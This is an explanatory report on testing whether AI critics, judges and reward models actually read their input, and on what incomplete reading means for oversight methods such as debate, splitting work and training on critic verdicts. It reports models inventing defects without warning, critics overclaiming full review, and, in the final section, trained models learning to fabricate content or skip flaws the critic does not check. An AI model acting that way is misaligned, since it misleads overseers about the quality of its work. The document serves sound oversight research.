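A list of facts can reveal an omission only if the missing fact is on it. Fox and colleagues tested how well a model could list the facts in consultations for which people had already written them down, and it recovered 646 of 650. This count excludes three of the 30 consultations, whose lists had failed an earlier check. Longer sources may be harder. The translation judges in Domhan and Zhu's experiments marked far fewer errors per page when they had to cover several documents in one reply, and a model listing the facts in a long report might also stop early. Splitting the source into short parts and listing the facts in each should reduce that risk.

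For some omissions, such as the pre-registration disclosures that Litvak deleted, there is no source from which to list the facts a text should include. The list has to come from outside the text, for example from a journal's reporting requirements.

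## How to test whether a critic has read the input

A critique alone seldom shows how much of the input it depends on. Testers can find out more in five ways.

| Test | What it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Change part of the input | Several versions of one document, with several runs on each | Whether the critique depends on that part |
| Plant defects at known places | Sound documents, and defects that someone has checked | Recall, overall and by position |
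| Log what enters the context | A complete record of the model's input | Coverage |
| Match the critique to the source | The full source | Whether the critic's quotations and claims are true |
| Compare with people who read everything | Expert time | Recall and precision on real defects |

In their survey of tests for AI research systems, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude that output checks, process checks and studies with people provide complementary information. This also applies to testing critics, because each of the five tests can mislead on its own.

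### Changing part of the input

The tester removes or replaces a passage that ought to affect the critique, then runs the critic on the original and the edited version. A third version with only harmless edits serves as a baseline, as in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. Each version needs several runs because a model's wording is partly random.

The air-quality paper would suit this test well. The AI reviewer wrongly objected that the authors had not corrected a known bias in their data, when the manuscript described a calibration that did so. If a tester deleted the calibration passage, the objection would become correct. Suppose the critic then raised it in nine of ten runs. If it also did so in nine of ten runs on the intact manuscript, the passage had no visible effect. If it did so in only two, the critic usually used the passage.

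Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *AI-Driven Review Systems*. They inserted errors into papers and compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions to learn which parts of a review people could trust.

An unchanged critique doesn't prove that the critic didn't use the passage. The critic may have used it and decided that other problems mattered more, especially if it could make only five comments. A changed critique can also mislead, because deleting a section shortens the document and leaves references to the missing section, and the critic may be reacting to those side effects.

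It therefore helps to look for one particular comment instead of comparing scores or comment counts. *ProReviewer* (2026) did this with 115 of the papers in which Dycke and Gurevych had inserted errors, and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Three existing reviewing methods, all running on a large Qwen model, caught 15% to 21% of the errors. The study's own system, a much smaller model trained for reviewing, caught 27%. These results don't conflict with Dycke and Gurevych's, because their averages could have failed to show detection rates this low and the newer study used different models.

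### Planting defects

To measure recall, the tester inserts defects into sound documents, runs the critic with its usual instructions and counts how many of the inserted defects it reports. To plot recall by position, the tester should put the same defect at different places in the document, which the financial-document benchmark did not do.

The best defects for testing whether a critic has read the input are those that contradict another passage in it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed a speed-up in one paper from 2.25 times to 2.5 times, while the results still reported 2.25. In another example, it replaced a statement that the training and test data did not overlap with a claim that the same data was used for both, although the setup section still described separate sets. A critic needs little knowledge of the field to find such contradictions, but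 it has to compare the two passages.

Other defects mostly test knowledge. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. The other six papers did not include a full proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to recognise that it was false. Because the papers were short, lost content is unlikely to explain the misses.

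It is hard to plant errors of the right difficulty. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found them almost at once, and he got good ones only by deleting text as well as altering it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used models to make their errors hard to find. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's main claims and wrote an error to undermine every claim, editing several passages where necessary to keep the text consistent.

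Xi and colleagues then removed errors that the same model judged too easy. Next, they told a fresh run of that model that the altered paper contained an error, had it search the paper, and discarded every error it found. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. They then dropped papers that failed to compile and kept one error per altered paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs.

Five models received the finished PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious first.

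| Model | Error among first 3 excerpts | Error among first 10 | Average number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 led Gemini by 19 points over ten excerpts but by only 3.5 points over three. Much of its lead therefore came from reporting more suspicions. The scoring also gave a model credit for flagging the right sentence even if its reason was wrong.

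These models have since been superseded, and the figures were never estimates of recall on ordinary errors, because the filter kept only errors that a model had already missed. The figures also don't show whether the models missed an error because they didn't read it or because it was too subtle, since Xi and colleagues did not give them the faulty passages alone.

GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had missed in an earlier run. The scoring was more lenient the second time, which explains some of this. But a model can also miss an error in one run and find it in the next, so a single miss doesn't show that the model can't find it.

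Some planted errors aren't real errors. People checked 118 of the errors in FLAWS and judged 110 of them valid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in 74 papers from fields including genomics and econometrics. The researchers checked 40 of these errors and found that 33 were real, two were not and five were ambiguous. On those 40, a critic that reported every real error and nothing else would score between 82.5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones were real.

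The test also needs copies without defects. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted contradictions in four long documents and made a clean version of each, to measure how often a model reports a contradiction where there is none.

### Logging what enters the context

The test needs a log of the exact text that reaches the model at each step and any text that the software later removes. The tester can then mark which lines of the source entered the context and which were still there when the critic wrote its verdict. OverclaimBench exposed false claims of a full review this way.

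The result depends on what counts as reading, and OverclaimBench used a lenient standard for counting a file as touched. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) set a much stricter rule for a judge of coding agents. The agents received notes saved from other work, and the judge, a DeepSeek model, had to decide whether each note had influenced the agent's actions.

Software checked what the judge had read before accepting a verdict. It counted only text that the judge had opened with a reading tool and that was still in its context. Search excerpts did not count. The required reading depended on the verdict. To decide that a note had no influence, the judge had to read every step the note could have influenced. To decide whether a note had helped or harmed the agent, it had to read on to the end of the task. If the judge hadn't done the required reading, it had to mark the point as undetermined.

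The judge assessed 15,271 sets of notes, and the software sent back 692 of them because the judge had not read enough. In 627 of these, the judge had decided that a note had little or no influence before reading all the relevant steps, so it could have missed influence in the steps it had not read.

The extra reading changed ratings in only eight of the 687 cases where the researchers could compare the first and final answers. But most of the notes were irrelevant to the task, so a judge could be right most of the time by assuming that a note had no influence. The reading rule should matter more where the easy guess is often wrong, such as when a critic assumes that a paper lacks some common analysis. Xu and colleagues did not compare the judge's ratings with people's, so it is unclear whether the eight changes were improvements.

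A log can prove that a model had access to a text, but not that the model used it. According to the same judge, the agents made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant notes that entered their context, depending on the memory system.

Xu and colleagues counted a note as used only if the agent acted on a detail that no earlier source had supplied. For example, if a note advises adding a delay between attempts to fetch a page, and the agent adds one it had already planned, the note does not count as used. The same reasoning works for critiques. A request for more datasets could come from a paper's title alone, but a comment that depends on an unusual figure found only on page 20 is good evidence that the critic used page 20.

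### Matching quotations and claims to the source

Software can check quotations with little compute by searching the source for the quoted words. The search should ignore line breaks and hyphens, which PDF conversion often changes.

Searching the input for the details a critic mentions can expose serious failures. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted misspellings, reversed statements and absurd phrases in academic papers. They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 180 of these defects in 60 papers, supplied one at a time, in small batches or in large ones. Detection got worse as the batches grew. The model's output included invented defects, such as a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with no warning that it had failed to process everything. Neither phrase was in any of the papers, so a text search would have found no match.

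A correct quotation shows only that the critic had access to the quoted sentence, not that it read the rest, as the air-quality review illustrates.

Most claims in a critique are paraphrases, so a person or another model has to check them. Claims that the paper leaves something out are the hardest to check, because confirming them means searching the whole paper.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a large benchmark for models that check reviews. They had a model rewrite sentences in human reviews of machine-learning papers to introduce claims the papers did not support, such as wrong numbers or invented comparisons. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 80% of single sentences but only 58% of whole reviews, where guessing would get about half right. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on such examples, reached 94% on sentences and 90% on whole reviews.

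The researchers also tested checkers on real mistakes. Two experts, working without any checker's output, compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers and found 20 that contained false or unsupported claims.

| Checker | Faulty reviews flagged, out of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, out of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on artificial errors | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 |
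| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 |

The trained model caught every faulty review, but only 7% of the reviews it flagged were faulty, compared with 85% for Claude. Its precision was low mainly because faulty reviews were rare. If half the reviews had been faulty, the same error rates would have made 82% of its flags correct. A benchmark in which half the items are faulty can therefore make a checker look far more useful than it would be in practice.

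The trained checker raised some false alarms when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the papers, because it treated the exaggeration as the reviewer's own. Lin and colleagues suggest using the checker as a first screen and passing the reviews it flags to a person or a stronger model. This would leave 272 reviews to check, and on these data it would find three more faulty reviews than Claude alone.

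Matching claims to the source can't reveal what the critic left out, so a short critique with one correct comment would pass.

### Comparing the critic with people

Planted defects may not resemble real ones, so people eventually have to read a sample of real work in full and list its faults. The tester compares their list with the critic's. Low recall can look like a failure to read even when it has another cause.

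*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge scored each test conversation for how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The judge could also note suspected bugs. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged none.

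The gate did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described problems with the customer's cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no scale for such problems, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system around it discarded its findings. They clearly show that the judge's notes had no effect on the gate. It is less clear that the notes were right, because the paper doesn't match each note to a defect that human reviewers confirmed. The judge wrote notes about 57% of the conversations. In a separate check of 80 conversations, one annotator found defects in 15 and another in nine, so many of the judge's notes may have been false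 alarms.

People miss defects too. One annotator flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, but they agreed on only eight. If they worked independently and every defect was equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the total number of defective conversations is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. The true number is probably higher, since both people tend to find the obvious defects and miss the subtle ones. A critic may find real defects that people overlooked, so someone should check its extra findings before counting them as false alarms.

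With a good human comparison, testers can correct the critic's figures for its errors. If a judge's recall is r and it wrongly flags a share f of sound work, then

true share of defective work = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 20%. If it never flags sound work, the true share of defective conversations is 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the true share is 33%. The formula gives zero or less for a judge that flags nothing, however many defects there are, so it could not have recovered the 23 defects that the gate missed.

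### Finding the step that failed

When a critic misses a known defect, the tester can trace the cause in this order:

1. Was the passage delivered? Search the text available to the critic, after any conversion or trimming, for the faulty passage.
2. Was it opened? Check whether its lines entered the critic's context and stayed there.
3. Can the critic recognise the defect? Give it only that passage, with the same instructions.
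4. Did the critic notice the defect but leave it out? Look for it in the critic's notes and drafts.

The first step alone can explain many misses. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) tested a generic AI reviewer, which found 11 of 27 planted defects. Seventeen of the defects concerned style conventions, generated code or citations, many of which a reviewer of the prose could not see. The reviewer found three of those 17 and eight of the other ten, so its overall recall of 41% is a poor measure of how well it read the text it received.

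The third step tests whether the critic missed an error because it lacked the knowledge to recognize it or because the error got lost in a long document. Liu and Shah ran a similar test in 2023. GPT-4 found five of the 13 errors when it received each short paper in one piece, and seven when it received a few sentences at a time. With so few papers, chance could explain the difference.

The excerpt must contain everything needed to recognise the defect. In one contract from *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, a section limits compensation to 200%, while a distant section removes the limit for data breaches. Neither section is wrong alone, so the critic needs both. The critic should also receive excerpts without defects, because a critic asked to find faults in one paragraph may object to anything.

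At the fourth step, notes can show that the critic found the defect, but a lack of notes is only weak evidence that the critic missed it. *ProReviewer*'s failure analysis found errors that the system had identified in its review log but left out of the final review, and a better reading strategy would not have prevented those omissions.

### A worked example with 100 defects

Suppose a tester plants one defect in each of 100 long reports. The critic finds 90 of the defects when it receives only the relevant passages. When it receives the full reports, it finds 60 of those 90 and none of the other 10.

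| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found in isolation and in the full report | 60 |
| Found in isolation but missed in the full report | 30 |
| Missed in both | 10 |

The critic missed 40 defects in the full reports, including ten that it couldn't recognise even in isolation. Of the 90 it could recognise in isolation, it missed 30, or a third, when the tester added the rest of the report.

Suppose the log shows that the passages for 12 of the 30 never entered the critic's context. Making the critic open every file might recover those 12. The passages for the other 18 were in its context, so those need a different fix, such as shorter sections or a higher limit on comments.

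To learn more about the 18, the tester could keep the full report in the prompt but tell the critic which page to check. If the critic then finds 15 of them, the length of the input was not the main obstacle. The first time, the critic probably either didn't examine the right page closely or found the defect but gave priority to others.

With only 100 defects, the results are uncertain. For a recall of 60%, the usual 95% margin of error is

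1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. The critic's recall on similar defects could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The lost third has a similar margin, from about 24% to 43%. Halving the margin takes four times as many defects.

The margin of error is much wider for recall by position. If the tester divides the 100 defects equally among five parts of the reports, each part has only 20, and a recall of 60% has a margin of about 21 points. A dip in the middle from 60% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

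Several defects in one document add less information than the same number in separate documents, because a critic that handles one document badly may miss many of them together. If ten reports contained ten defects each and results within a report had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow from about 10 points to 13. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* allows for this by resampling whole papers when it calculates its margins. Running the critic repeatedly on the same defects averages out the randomness between runs but doesn't make the set of defects more representative.

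### Critics that recognise a planted defect

A planted defect can be easier to notice than a real one. For example, a mention of a squirrel in a paper on supply chains stands out much more than a wrong denominator. Parekh and colleagues' model imitated the planted phrases when it invented defects, so it had picked up what kind of answer was expected. Subtler edits can also leave traces, such as a sentence in a different style from its neighbours or a changed number that no longer matches the rest of the paper.

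If a published paper was in the critic's training data, the critic could also detect an altered result from memory, without comparing the relevant passages. Xi and colleagues reduced this risk by using papers first posted after January 2025, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran until March of that year.

Models may also read more carefully when they recognise a test. A prompt that mentions an inserted error reveals the test, and so does a folder the model saw in training. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by mixing the damaged documents with intact and harmlessly edited ones, and by placing them among ordinary work with the usual instructions.

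The log can then be used to check whether the test reflects how the agent normally reads. If an agent opens 95% of the files in test folders but only 60% in comparable everyday work, the test overstates how well it normally reads. If the shares are similar, the test is more credible, although the agent could still be using the files more carefully during the test.

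## What incomplete reading does to oversight by AI critics

People who use a critic in daily work usually act on its comments without testing it or logging what it reads. Four ways of supervising AI work rely on these comments or on AI verdicts, and each rests on an assumption about what the models have read.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes about reading |
|---|---|---|
| Critique shown to people | A critic lists faults and a person decides what to do about them | The critic uses the parts that the person will not get to |
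| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge | The debater with the right answer has found the passage that proves it |
| Splitting | Several models or people each check one part, and someone combines the results | Each fault is visible within one part and survives the combining |
| Training on AI verdicts | A model learns from the scores of a critic, judge or reward model | The score depends on all of the work |

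### What silence is worth

If a critic reports no flaw, its silence is some evidence that the work is sound. Let p be the chance of a flaw beforehand, r the critic's recall, and f the share of sound reports on which it raises a false alarm. Then

P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports contain a serious flaw, and the critic has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It passes 20 of the flawed reports and 720 of the sound ones, so a report that passes has a 20 in 740 chance, or 2.7%, of being flawed.

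If the critic uses only half of each report and its recall falls to 45%, it misses 110 of the flawed reports. The chance that a report it passes is flawed is then 110 in 830, or about 13%, which is only a third lower than the original risk. The user still receives the same "no problems found" as before. About 100 of the 110 missed flaws are in the half that the critic didn't use, so a user who knew which half that was would know where to look.

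| Recall | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 45% | 10% | 13.3% | 53% |
| 45% | 2% | 12.3% | 85% |

The last row shows that fewer false alarms make complaints much more credible but hardly change how strongly silence suggests that there is no error. This matters for OpenAI's code reviewer, which the company tuned for precision over recall to keep developers' trust, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). The reviewer handles more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. That rate is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't cover changes that passed without one.

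Many critics always report some weaknesses, because their instructions ask for a list of them. The same calculation then applies to each kind of flaw separately. For example, a review with eight comments on the experiments may have none on the proofs.

### Critics that miss the same parts

Adding critics helps a lot if they miss different things. Three critics with a recall of 45% would together miss only 17% of flaws if their misses were independent (0.55³). If all three skip the same half of each report, they miss at least 50%, and adding more critics that skip that half would not lower this minimum. If the group's combined false alarm rate is 10% and none of the three reports a flaw, the chance that there is one is 4.4% in the first case and 12.2% in the second.

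Current models' errors are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier judges from different companies, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, they would coincide on about 5%, so when one judge is wrong, the other would also be wrong about six times out of ten.

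Choosing critics from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers, but in the 2026 study, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using better models may make the problem worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and that harder questions explain little of this increase.

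Even systems of different kinds can fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which specialise in giving verdicts. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. If the raters disagreed, some of the answers counted as shared errors may be defensible.

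These studies measured wrong verdicts, not unread passages, so shared gaps in knowledge could explain much of the overlap. But there are good reasons to expect shared gaps in reading too. Critics that receive a document from the same PDF converter all miss any equation the converter dropped. Agents that start from the same list of file names will probably open the same promising files. OpenAI's code reviewer also shares a blind spot with the code's author whenever that author is an AI, because Trębacz and colleagues use versions of the same Codex model to write code and to review it.

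*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors correlate, and using a small set of trusted answers to decide when to do so. This makes the group's confidence more realistic, but it can't reveal a flaw that no judge found. A more direct remedy for gaps in reading is to start each critic on a different part of the input and compare their logs afterwards for files that none of them opened. Using a stronger critic doesn't make up for missing material. Kumar and colleagues found that a frontier judge without the source did worse than a mid-tier judge with it.

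### Critiques shown to people

The simplest of the four methods is to show the critique to a person, who makes the decision. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. With a model's critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They also found 50% more of the flaws that other people had written into summaries to mislead them. Most of the source texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, so anyone who doubted a critique could read the whole passage in minutes. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when only the critic can read all the material.

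In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code, using ChatGPT answers in which paid contractors had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

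People also skim, or at least miss a great deal. McAleese and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

When the contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but rarely added any. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones, so the people improved the critic's precision but did little for its recall. That is a poor match for a critic that reads incompletely, because the person has to supply what the critic left out. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that the answers were short and that the work focused on errors a critic can point out in one place.

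Newer studies suggest that people rely on AI help most when they should not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard, low-confidence questions. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had right. On the 76 it had wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

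Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critic could likewise show the passages behind its comments, list the pages it never opened, and leave the verdict to the person.

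An incomplete critic is usually still worth having if it adds to a person's review. Suppose a person working alone finds 50% of flaws, and a critic finds 45%, with each missing flaws independently of the other. Together they find 72.5%. If the person reads less carefully because of the critic and finds only 20% unaided, the pair still finds 56%. The pair does worse than the person did alone only if the person's own recall falls below about 9%. That can happen if the person stops reading and only approves or rejects the critic's comments. Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance by developers as a risk of their own system.

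AI critics may also read material that human reviewers skip. Several of the scientists who graded reviews for Kim and colleagues praised the AI reviewers for going through a paper's code. One of them thought the human reviewers were very good and wrote that the AI did better only in going through the code.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The first conference-wide trial of AI peer review took place at AAAI-26, a large meeting on artificial intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. They took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

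The system ran on GPT-5. Early tests had shown that the model misread equations and tables in PDFs, so it also received each paper as converted text. Five stages then examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Another stage merged the findings into a draft review, which the model checked against the paper and then revised.

Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes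 to AI reviewing.

Of the reviewers and chairs surveyed, 49.4% agreed that the AI overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. A similar share, 46.6%, agreed that it raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. These impressions don't show whether the AI overlooked points because it missed the relevant passage or because it misjudged the passage's importance. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

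Biswas and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt given the same task.

| Type of error | Errors | Found with one prompt | Found by the matching stage | Found in the final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
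| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found half again as many errors as the single prompt, but it also used more computation and could run code and search the web. Every paper reviewed in the benchmark had been altered, so the benchmark doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 10% and one paper in five had a flaw, a paper would still have a 9% chance of having a flaw when the full system reported none, and a 14% chance when the single prompt reported none.

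In the row for significance, errors were lost at the last of the four steps, reporting. The stage that looked for these errors found 82, but the final review mentioned only 69. For the other 13, the model had used the passage and recognised the fault, but the comment disappeared when the findings were merged.

### Splitting the work into parts

The AAAI-26 system split the review by question and gave every stage the whole paper. A system can instead split the material itself. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of novels and then summarise the summaries, so people could check each step without reading the book. Iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes, generalises this idea by combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard one.

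Splitting the input among several readers works well against skipped material. In the file-review experiment, agents read more of the folder and reported more planted defects when they had to delegate. Each reader also has fewer faults to list in one reply because its part is short.

When each reader sees only part of a report, no one compares distant parts. In a report with 200 figures, any of 19,900 pairs might conflict. If ten readers get one section each, with 20 figures per section, each can compare 190 pairs, or 1,900 in all. No reader sees both figures in more than nine in ten of the pairs. To cover them all, someone would have to read every pair of sections together. There are 45 such pairs, so the readers would read nine times the length of the report in total.

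A solution that needs less compute is to have each reader pass a list of figures, definitions and claims to a final reader, which compares the lists. This catches a growth rate that differs between two chapters. It is less likely to catch an assumption in chapter 2 that invalidates the method in chapter 7, because the reader of chapter 2 has no reason to list that assumption. The final reader also works from summaries and may lose comments when merging them, as the AAAI-26 system did.

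Splitting a task doesn't always make it easier for people, either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested help with subtasks. On questions the AI had right, people did 25.1 points worse with this help than with the AI's top two answers. By subtraction, they did about 8 points worse than people with no help, but there were only 46 such questions, so that difference could be chance.

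### Debate and the ignored passage

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers before a weaker judge. Each model is supposed to point out what the other ignored. The hope is that the best strategy for both is to tell the truth convincingly.

The air-quality review wrongly complained that a paper had not corrected a known bias. An opponent with a reason to defend the paper could quote the eight lines that describe the calibration. Software could confirm that the quotation is in the manuscript, and the judge would need to read only those lines to settle the dispute.

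*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge had only the debate, which was limited to 900 words. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

| Judge | No help | One model arguing for an assigned answer | Debate |
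|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of what the judge lacked. The middle column shows consultancy, in which a single model defends a wrong answer half the time. With human judges, consultancy most often failed because the judges didn't draw out key quotations that the model had withheld. In a debate, the opponent could supply those quotations.

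Language-model judges were most accurate when they received only verified quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Arguing freely made it easier for debaters to lie about the story. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations.

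These results depend on hiding the text from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the judge couldn't see the article, it did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when it could read the article itself. When nothing was hidden, debate helped little or not at all. Training the debaters may also improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of hidden story, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the gain at about 4%.

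Hiding the story from the judge is in some ways a good model of incomplete reading, since a judge that can't get through a long record is in much the same position as one that never received it. But the debaters in these tests could easily read 7,000 tokens, while a debate over a million tokens of code would depend on debaters that skip files themselves.

Two debaters also protect against missed files less well than two cooperating readers would, because a debater gains by withholding a file that supports the other side. Suppose each debater has a 60% chance of opening the file that settles a dispute, and they choose files independently. At least one opens it in 84% of debates, but the judge sees the decisive passage only in the 60% where the debater it supports opens the file. If both debaters miss it, the judge may confidently choose between two answers that ignore it.

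Disputes over whether a paper omits something, such as a calibration, are also harder, because no quotation can prove the omission. The judge has to infer it from the opponent's failure to quote a calibration, and that failure is weaker evidence when the opponent is less likely to find one that exists. Suppose the chance that the paper contains a calibration is 50% beforehand. If the opponent would find it 90% of the time, its failure to do so lowers the chance to 9%. If the opponent would find it only 45% of the time, the chance is still 35%.

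A real quotation can also mislead. One debater may quote a contract clause that limits compensation, and the software will verify the quotation even though a distant section lifts the limit in some cases. The judge learns this only if the opponent has found that section.

Recent experiments mostly give the judge all the material and test whether it can use a critic's objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding this critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to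 summarise its objection without checking it. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one.

One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a full debate may not be worth running for problems like these. This may not hold for long documents, where the opponent can use its reply to quote a passage that the critic missed.

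Other 2026 results also depend heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that, in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed account easier to check, but if both models skipped the same file, their agreement leaves the judge no sign that anything is in dispute.

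### Training on a critic's verdicts

In training, the critic's verdict becomes the reward, so a passage the critic doesn't read can affect what the model learns to do. Suppose a model writes reports with a main text and an appendix, and the critic's score depends only on the main text. Two reports with the same main text get the same reward, even if one appendix is correct and the other is invented. If a correct appendix takes more effort or length, and training discourages either, then training favours inventing it.

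Suppose a model loses 1 point for each flaw the critic catches, and avoiding a flaw takes effort equivalent to 0.2 points. The model does better by avoiding a flaw if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the critic catches 90% of flaws in the first half of every report and none in the second, the model has a reason to avoid flaws only in the first half. If the critic instead reads a randomly chosen half each time, its overall recall is still 45%, but each flaw now has a 45% chance of getting caught wherever it is, so the model does better by avoiding all of them. For training, which parts a critic skips can matter more than how much it skips. Random selection works only if the model can't predict which half the critic will read.

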